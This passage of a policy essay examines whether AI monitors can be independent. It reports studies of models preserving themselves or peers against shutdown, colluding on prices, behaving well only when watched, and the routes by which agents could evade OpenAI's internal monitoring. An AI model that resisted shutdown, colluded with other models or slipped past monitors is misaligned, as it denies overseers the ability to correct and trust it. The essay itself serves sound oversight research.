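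In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang reports a separate experiment in which four models faced shutdown decisions. When the scenario included another model, the rate at which GPT-4o acted to preserve itself rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 2% to 83%. These rates measure how a model responds to its own shutdown when another model is involved, so they are weaker evidence of how it would judge another model's misconduct. Yang also found that some models protected the peer, while others complied fully with the shutdown.

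Prompts can produce this behaviour artificially. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team traced earlier self-preservation results to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without that language, which businesses rarely use, the risk fell to almost nothing. A member of the original peer-preservation team told Fortune that their prompts contained no such language.

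The scoring scenario resembles monitoring because one model judges another's work and the result has consequences. But the agent had done poor work rather than broken a rule. The judge also knew that a low score meant shutdown and had read about its history with the agent, neither of which an ordinary monitor needs to know. Some Claude models refused the task because they considered the shutdown unethical, and a refusal is at least visible to the operator.

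### Pricing agents

Experiments on pricing test whether models can coordinate without messages when they profit from it. Most use a game named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, in which firms with similar products set their prices simultaneously, round after round. If each firm charges the best price for itself given what the others charge, the market is at its competitive level, known as the Nash equilibrium. If the firms set prices to maximise their joint profit, they charge as much as a monopoly would. Researchers place the observed profit between these two points:

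$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}},$$

where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^{N}$ the competitive profit and $\pi^{M}$ the monopoly profit. A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means the profit of a perfect cartel.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports on pairs of firms run by copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Each unit cost $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was about $1.93. The prompt told the agents to maximise profit and did not mention collusion. In 20 runs of 300 rounds each, they charged $1.67 on average. Their profit per round was 27.36, compared with 22.30 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so they gained 44% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing ($\Delta$ = 0.44).

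Larger models can come closer to the monopoly outcome. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, ran the game with nine models, again with copies of one model competing against each other. With two firms, $\Delta$ was 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.56 for GPT-5. With three firms, it fell to 0.36 and 0.27, which fits Drexler's view that collusion is harder with more participants. Most of the smaller open models earned less than the competitive profit. The three-firm figures come from six runs per model, and Sonnet's results varied widely from run to run.

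A model may charge a high price simply because it plays the game badly, so a high price doesn't prove coordination. When the DeepSeek agents were supposed to maximise demand, which calls for the lowest possible price, they charged $1.84, more than when they were trying to maximise profit. Some of what the formula counts as collusion may therefore be a tendency to overcharge.

It is also unclear whether a monitor could find the collusion by reading the agents' reasoning. The Claude models in Lee and Park's experiment stated their cooperative intentions and priced accordingly. In the DeepSeek experiment, however, the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it compete or collude, which moved $\Delta$ from 0.01 to 0.78. A judge reading the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of a panel of seven judges tracked the change. The adjustment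 was artificial, but it shows that a model's behaviour can change greatly while its reasoning reads much the same.

Pricing is less like monitoring than the peer-preservation experiments are. A pricing agent earns more when prices stay high, meets its rival hundreds of times and can punish it by undercutting. A monitor normally gains nothing from approving a bad record and may see each session only once. But an operator could accidentally create a similar incentive by rewarding the agent and the monitor together for finished tasks, since a flag that stopped the work would then lose both of them the reward.

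### Trust or capability

If collusion is a real risk, the obvious response is to use a trusted monitor. It will miss more, but the operator can worry less about hidden plans.

The GDPR requires a data protection officer to be both qualified and independent, so a controller cannot trade one for the other. A controller can satisfy both because knowing more about data protection law doesn't make a person more inclined to cover things up. With AI monitors, however, greater capability is one of the reasons for distrust.

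The choice can be put as a formula. Suppose a trusted monitor misses a share $m_T$ of misconduct through lack of ability, and a stronger monitor would miss only $m_U$ if it were honest. There is a probability $q$ that the stronger monitor colludes, in which case it passes everything. Its expected miss rate is then

$$q + (1-q)\,m_U,$$

and it beats the trusted monitor if

$$q < \frac{m_T - m_U}{1 - m_U}.$$

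If the trusted monitor misses 40% and an honest strong one would miss 10%, the two are expected to catch the same amount when the chance that the strong monitor covers for the model is 0.30/0.90, or one in three. An operator could therefore have serious doubts about the strong monitor and still expect it to catch more.

That conclusion is too optimistic, partly because nobody knows how to measure $q$. A colluding monitor might behave perfectly on a test set and let through only the misconduct that matters most to its goals. Average miss rates also hide the fact that the trusted monitor reliably catches 60% of misconduct, while the strong one may catch none. Running both monitors and reviewing whatever either one flags helps in this example. If $q$ is one in three and honest errors are independent, the expected miss rate falls to 16%, compared with 40% for either monitor alone. Reviewers have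 more false flags to read, however, and the gain shrinks if the monitors share blind spots.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides better evidence on how much a stronger monitor detects. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent cheated. OpenAI built 13 evaluations to measure this and tested a range of monitors on the same agent, GPT-5 Thinking. Larger and more capable monitors generally did better, and reasoning models improved when they had more time to think.

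Monitors also did far worse when they saw only an agent's actions and answers than when they saw its reasoning. With another agent, o4-mini, extra thinking time improved the monitor faster when it could read the reasoning. So an operator with a weak but trusted monitor can recover some of the lost ability by giving it more time and fuller records. OpenAI's post reports these results as trends, without figures for how much of the gap this closes.

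The operator can also make the agent easier to read. OpenAI found that a smaller agent with more thinking time could roughly match a larger one that thinks briefly, while being easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". Asking follow-up questions also helped, mainly because of the reasoning they prompted. The answers added less, which suggests that the agents revealed less in their answers than in their reasoning.

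These measurements are still unsettled. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) corrected part of the method. Some of the tests add a hint or another change to a task and check whether a monitor can tell that it altered the agent's behaviour. The old method kept every task on which the change seemed to have an effect, including many where the effect was due to chance. As a result, monitors appeared to get worse at detecting sandbagging as the agent's training went on. The new method uses some of the runs to select tasks and the rest to score them. It left too few valid tasks in the later stages of training to report a result, so the apparent decline was an artefact.

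Guan and colleagues also point out that an agent's reasoning can fail to support monitoring because something is missing from it or because the monitor can't follow it. Missing steps do no harm if the monitor can fill them in. For example, an agent doing long multiplication need not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. By the same logic, a monitor that resembles the agent may follow its shorthand better than a dissimilar one would, although resemblance also makes shared errors and collusion more likely.

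Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a model rate whether people could follow agents' reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Leading models scored well, but the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, present their method as a complement to tests against models that deliberately evade monitoring. The method doesn't measure a monitor's honesty, so a high score shows that a monitor could detect misconduct but leaves open whether it would report it.

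A weaker model isn't always more honest, either. In the peer-preservation replication, smaller models in the Qwen3.5 family tended to protect their peers more than larger ones did, though the tendency didn't fall steadily with size. In pricing, by contrast, the leading models colluded most. Operators trust weak monitors because they doubt that such models can carry out a hidden plan over time, but a monitor can be lenient without a plan.

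### Borrowing from cartel enforcement

Competition authorities have long dealt with parties who know about misconduct and keep quiet. Idowu and colleagues sort the authorities' methods into groups and ask how each might work for AI agents. Several of these methods depend on a party that fears punishment and remains the same party over time, and a model may do neither.

Leniency is the clearest case. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for running a cartel. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. An offer of immunity makes cartel members race to confess, because each fears that another will confess first. Two copies of a model have less reason for that fear, since a copy that would stay silent can expect the other to do the same. An operator can also easily reset or copy an agent, and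 a fresh copy has no record to be forgiven and may not expect to exist long enough to be punished.

A monitor's job is to inform on the agent, so immunity adds little. Rewards for informers carry over better, if the operator gives them as points during training. The size of the reward relative to the penalty then determines how likely misconduct must be before the monitor gains by flagging it. If a confirmed flag earns 9 points and a false one loses 1, the monitor gains on average by flagging anything with more than a 10% chance of being misconduct. If those numbers are swapped, the chance must be above 90%. Somebody has to confirm the flags, and Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could learn to file false reports against others, or take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward.

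Sanctions change an AI's behaviour mainly by training it. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations by Chica and colleagues in which a large enough penalty brought collusion between simple pricing programs close to zero. Those programs adjusted themselves after every penalty. The agents in the DeepSeek experiment did not learn in this way, and when a "warden" model fined them, $\Delta$ fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. Telling the agents that somebody would monitor their behaviour brought $\Delta$ to 0.28, but that difference is also uncertain. Instructing them to avoid collusion raised the price to $1.90 and lowered the firms' profits, which left both buyers and firms worse off, though GPT-5.4 followed such instructions better.

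Banning an offending model is even less useful, because a developer can change it slightly and release it under a new name, and nobody has settled how much change makes a different model. Retraining changes the model itself but may correct only the behaviour that someone caught. Rivera and colleagues studied monitors deliberately trained to collude and found that correcting one kind of collusion greatly reduced other kinds but did not eliminate them. The peer-preservation replication followed one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. By the end, the model copied its peer's weights less often but more often behaved well only when it believed someone was watching, and the total across all kinds of misbehaviour hardly changed.

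Regulators rotate their staff because people who deal with the same company for years can come to see things its way. A monitor that starts every session without memory doesn't build up that familiarity, and the peer-preservation results are a good reason not to give it memory. Replacing one copy of a model with another changes nothing, but rotating between different models can help because an agent can't count on getting the lenient one. If one of four monitors colludes and the operator assigns them at random, an agent that misbehaves in three sessions has about a 1.6% chance (0.25³) of drawing the colluding monitor every time. The operator must not choose the monitor case by case, or it could send awkward sessions to the lenient one. The Thuringian authority feared that managers would do something similar with two data protection officers.

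Copying and resetting AI systems weakens audits less than other safeguards, because audits rely on records and work even if the monitor doesn't fear punishment. If a monitor has knowingly passed 20 bad sessions among thousands of good ones, an auditor who rereads a random 5% of everything it passed has a 64% chance of drawing at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). Idowu and colleagues favour random audits alongside audits triggered by warning signs, since agents may learn to behave well when they can predict scrutiny.

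Because an AI monitor can be copied, its auditor can run a test that isn't possible with people, showing fresh copies the same record several times with the agent's name changed or the consequences of a flag removed. If the score for the deleted logs rises from 10 to 80 when the agent appears to come from another company, the monitor was able to detect the problem. The change might come from bias rather than deliberate concealment, but either way the operator can't rely on the original score. An unchanged score is less informative, since the monitor may be unable to detect the deletion, or may detect it and score it low for any agent. The auditor must first recognise the misconduct, so another copy of the monitor is a poor choice for rereading the sample.

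## Can a developer independently monitor its own models?

At the leading AI companies, the developer usually runs the audits that would expose a lenient monitor. The developer also trained both the monitor and the model it watches.

### What developers disclose

In October 2026, OpenAI described four layers of automated checks on its internal agents: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond only after these checks, so an employee who opens a case sees only what the company's software has flagged. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current traffic. It now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest.

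Anthropic described many of its internal monitoring and security systems in a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* suggests an automated monitor of a model's written reasoning as a first safeguard against deception, while models can reason well only in ways a monitor can read. The framework describes a plan, whereas OpenAI reports on a system in use.

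For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. They took part voluntarily in what METR calls a pilot exercise.

### Who bears the cost of a flag?

When a monitor flags something, the developer feels the effects immediately. A reviewer has to read the record, an engineer may have to wait, and a serious finding can delay a release. If the monitor misses something, the developer may not notice any harm, or the harm may fall on somebody else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

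Suppose that handling a flag costs $200 in staff time and delay, and that undetected misconduct does $10,000 of damage. Flagging a session is worthwhile if the chance of misconduct is above 2%, because 2% of $10,000 is $200. But if only $2,000 of the damage falls on the developer, its own break-even point is 10%. A developer that simply minimised its costs would leave sessions with a 2% to 10% chance of misconduct unread, even if nobody there was trying to hide anything.

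A developer's interests match the public's when the developer would bear all the damage from a monitoring failure. For example, a company whose agents might sabotage its own code has good reason to want a strict monitor. Its interests diverge from the public's when outsiders would be harmed, or when a problem flagged by the monitor could delay or stop a launch.

OpenAI's experience with its long-running model includes some of both. When the model misbehaved during internal use, OpenAI paused access to it, which deprived its own researchers of a powerful tool. It then built the monitor that can pause a session, and tested it by replaying a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and kept tuning the system "to reduce unnecessary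 interruptions without weakening the safeguards".

Each step was reasonable, and OpenAI deserves credit for the pause. But it also picked the test cases, graded the misses, set the threshold and decided that the result was good enough. Its account doesn't give catch rates from before and after the tuning, so readers have to take its word that the safeguards didn't get weaker.

### What outsiders found at OpenAI

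From 21 July to 11 August 2026, two outsiders examined OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. One worked for METR and the other for Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), they mainly wanted to know what share of the agents' activity the company monitored and whether agents could in principle disable or subvert the monitoring system.

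Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives estimates that between 75% and 94% of the agent traffic that stronger models sent through OpenAI's main programming interface was eligible for monitoring, meaning OpenAI intended to monitor it. For internal agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the figure was 99.2%. The estimates excluded a separate research service whose size METR could not determine. Monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began, although METR heard that OpenAI had monitored some of them between March and June.

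Even an excellent monitor can't catch misconduct in sessions it doesn't read. If a monitor reads 75% of all sessions and catches 80% of the misconduct in them, it catches 60% of the total, assuming misconduct is equally common in the unread sessions. At 94% coverage, it catches about 75%. A test on stored records would show 80% in both cases, because it includes only records that the monitor is given.

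Eligible traffic did not always reach the monitor either. METR estimated that a fault had probably left around 10% of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored between May and July. In March, OpenAI had said that less than 0.1% of coding-agent traffic fell outside its monitor's coverage. The two figures cover different periods and may not measure quite the same thing, so OpenAI's figure could have been accurate when published, but anyone who relied on it in June would have been badly misled.

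The researchers also found several ways agents could have avoided the monitor. More reassuringly, the monitor appeared to fail on fewer than 0.2% of requests, and with minor exceptions it saw everything the agent saw.

OpenAI told METR that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards and significantly changed the system's intended coverage. METR has not checked this. OpenAI also said the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

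It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the outsiders. OpenAI was already expanding the system when they arrived, and its staff had noticed the Codex fault before the exercise and fixed it during the three weeks. The outsiders clearly contributed a public estimate of coverage that did not come from the company, and they found weaknesses that METR describes as novel.

### Who controlled the report?

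Constantin (2026) reports in *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* that the researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's prompts and settings, and that they interviewed about a dozen employees. They worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site.

The METR and Redwood researchers had much less control over what other people could learn. OpenAI's researchers and security staff received a 61-page report. The leaders of METR and Redwood received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted, so even they could not check all of their employees' work. The public got a short post, from which OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion". METR had agreed to these terms in advance and says it stands by every finding in the post.

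METR also had no right to describe the redactions without OpenAI's agreement. The terms of its investigation of the Hugging Face incident a few weeks later were better, because they allowed METR to state that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust a redacted report without seeing the redacted material.

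An earlier exercise at Anthropic had a similar design. METR (2026) reports that one of its employees spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. He found several new vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report. Anthropic received his 26-page write-up, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published more detail in May, including his view that the monitoring would very likely catch some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not all of them.

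### Employee-level access

In September 2026, after a similar pledge by Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same level of access as employees. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

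Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, without employee-level access. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends and can request the removal of non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

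A data protection officer would find some of these terms unacceptable, because officers decide what to audit and have access to whatever their tasks require. Transluce depends on OpenAI, the company it is assessing, for both scope and access. In return, Transluce may publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation receives the unredacted report, much as an officer's advice goes directly to top management.

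Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, negotiated similar rights. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

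According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had said publicly by early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that as a result Apollo might be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. The right to disclose limits therefore has some value, but it didn't secure the access.

Most of these agreements do not focus on the monitor. Apollo's covers whether safeguards would detect subversion, and METR has provisionally agreed to test the monitoring system again.

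### Lessons from company audits

Financial regulators have dealt with the same conflict for decades, because investors rely on auditors who are paid by the companies they audit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission starts from the principles that auditors may not audit their own work, act as management or an employee of the client, serve as its advocate, or have interests that conflict with the client's.

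The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services in a single year. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans a public company's auditor from keeping the company's books, designing its financial information systems or taking over its internal audit.

These bans apply fairly directly to AI monitoring. A firm that builds or tunes a developer's monitor could not also audit it, and a firm that sets the threshold or closes flags would be acting as management. An auditor could recommend a fix, as a data protection officer may, but if it wrote the fix and then certified it, it would be reviewing its own work. Goodfire may face this problem because it will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like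 contract work. The work is useful, but it would make Goodfire a poor choice to certify the same runs later.

Separating the roles still leaves the auditor dependent on the client's money. The Act therefore puts a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. The lead partner on an audit has to step down from that role after five years. A firm generally can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm within the previous year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* likewise has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

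Like METR in the Hugging Face investigation, Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, only free computing. An unpaid evaluator still depends on developers, because only a handful of them train the most capable models, whereas an accounting firm that loses a client can look for another among thousands of companies. An evaluator may therefore soften a report to be invited back. This would be hard to prove, much like the "prior compliance" that worried the EU's judges.

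An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that who picks and pays the auditor matters a great deal. Industrial plants there chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians recheck some of their measurements. False reports that a plant met the pollution standard fell by 80%, and the plants with assigned auditors then polluted less. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result does not show which mattered most.

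Auditing an AI monitor would take far more access and skill than measuring smoke. But the plants' experience suggests that developers could keep paying for audits if someone else chose the auditors and checked their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. The question is fair, though she has an interest in the answer because her firm sells such assessments. In American finance, a public oversight board inspects the audit firms. AI evaluators have voluntary standards, such as the minimum operating conditions that Transluce will use to document its pilot.

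### Three degrees of separation

| | Protected internal team | Paid outside auditor | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can end its work? | The developer, within limits | The developer, by not renewing the contract | Lawmakers |
| What can it see? | Potentially every session, live | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the law lets it demand |
| How quickly can it act? | Within minutes | Within weeks | Often within months |
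| What might make it lenient? | Careers and loyalty to colleagues | The hope of another contract | Political pressure |

An internal monitoring team is in roughly the same position as a data protection officer employed by the company they oversee. The developer could strengthen the team's independence by forbidding product teams to change its thresholds, or by requiring outside consent before anyone dismisses its head. Even then, the team would still be part of a company that wants to release its products.

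A public authority could meet the standard of complete independence that EU law sets for data protection regulators. The European Commission's AI Office has strong powers on paper. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself or through independent experts, and request access to source code. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October 2026 the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on subjects including security, external evaluation and how they monitor people's use of their models, as Bot Mutiny notes, citing Euronews.

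No authority could realistically read tens of millions of coding sessions as they happen, and it would be undesirable for a government to try. An authority is better suited to checking whether the developer's monitor works and whether anyone has weakened it. Finance combines three levels of oversight, with internal auditors, an outside firm and a regulator above both.

### What do the rules require?

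In the United States, the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement that *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) identifies as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its supporters call it "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord provides for internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal). The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to follow with control standards and board reviews in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The accord covers monitoring, but nobody has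 the power to enforce it because the commitment is only moral.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and still find no qualified evaluator. The code lists monitoring of inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards, but it has no rule on who may change the monitor or its threshold.

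California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as the risk of an event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the law does not require the developer to use any.

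A developer could satisfy this law with a framework that lets its product teams set the monitor's threshold. But once a developer publishes a framework, it must comply or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and it must publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days of making it. If a developer chose to include a ban on product teams setting the threshold, the ban would be enforceable.

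The same law protects the people who read the flags. A developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger internally or to the authorities. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Data protection officers have similar protection, including the burden of proof that the Brussels court imposed. This protection does not stop the developer from replacing the software those employees rely on.

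New York's RAISE Act, a similar transparency law, takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. A monitor's flags could be the first sign of such an incident, so a developer with a weak monitor would have fewer incidents to report. Any law based on reporting would therefore give developers an incentive to keep their monitors weak.

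Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Evaluators who worked there permanently could follow changes to a monitor as they happened, which a three-week visit does not allow. Their independence would depend on who chose them and who could remove them. David Sacks, an adviser to President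 Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules to suit itself.

### The case against outsiders

Giving outsiders access to a monitor also creates risks. Anyone who can read its prompts could leak them, deliberately or by accident, and a published description might end up in the training data of the models being monitored. METR's reviewer at Anthropic said that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the agents not knowing how it worked. That is a reason to keep the details secret, but also a reason not to rely on secrecy, because agents that work on a company's internal code may learn the details anyway. A developer can avoid most of the added exposure by giving a full report to a board committee or an authority and publishing a shorter one.

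Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and an evaluator may work with several competitors in the same year. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal models protects OpenAI's plans, but it also hides findings about unreleased models, which a company's own staff and agents may use for months before anyone outside does.

Outsiders also know less than the developer does. In three weeks at OpenAI, the two researchers could not measure one of its services, and their limited access kept them from checking whether any agent had exploited the gaps. OpenAI had never logged some of the data they needed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) treats such difficulties as a reason to give evaluators the same access as employees. It argues that risk depends partly on things that tests of a finished model can't reveal, such as whether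 a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo would benefit from such a policy, but much of the outsiders' ignorance comes from restrictions that the developer could lift.

An outside organisation may also be no better at recognising misconduct. If it reads the records with a language model, even one from another developer, that model may miss the same misconduct as the monitor.

Finally, outside review can be slow. METR's post described the OpenAI system as of 21 July but came out on 22 October, when OpenAI had already changed a good deal. Developers want part of this delay. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is sensible when the finding would help an agent or an attacker. Repairs don't have to wait for publication, because an evaluator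 on site can report a fault the same day. Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix one of the bugs that METR's reviewer found.
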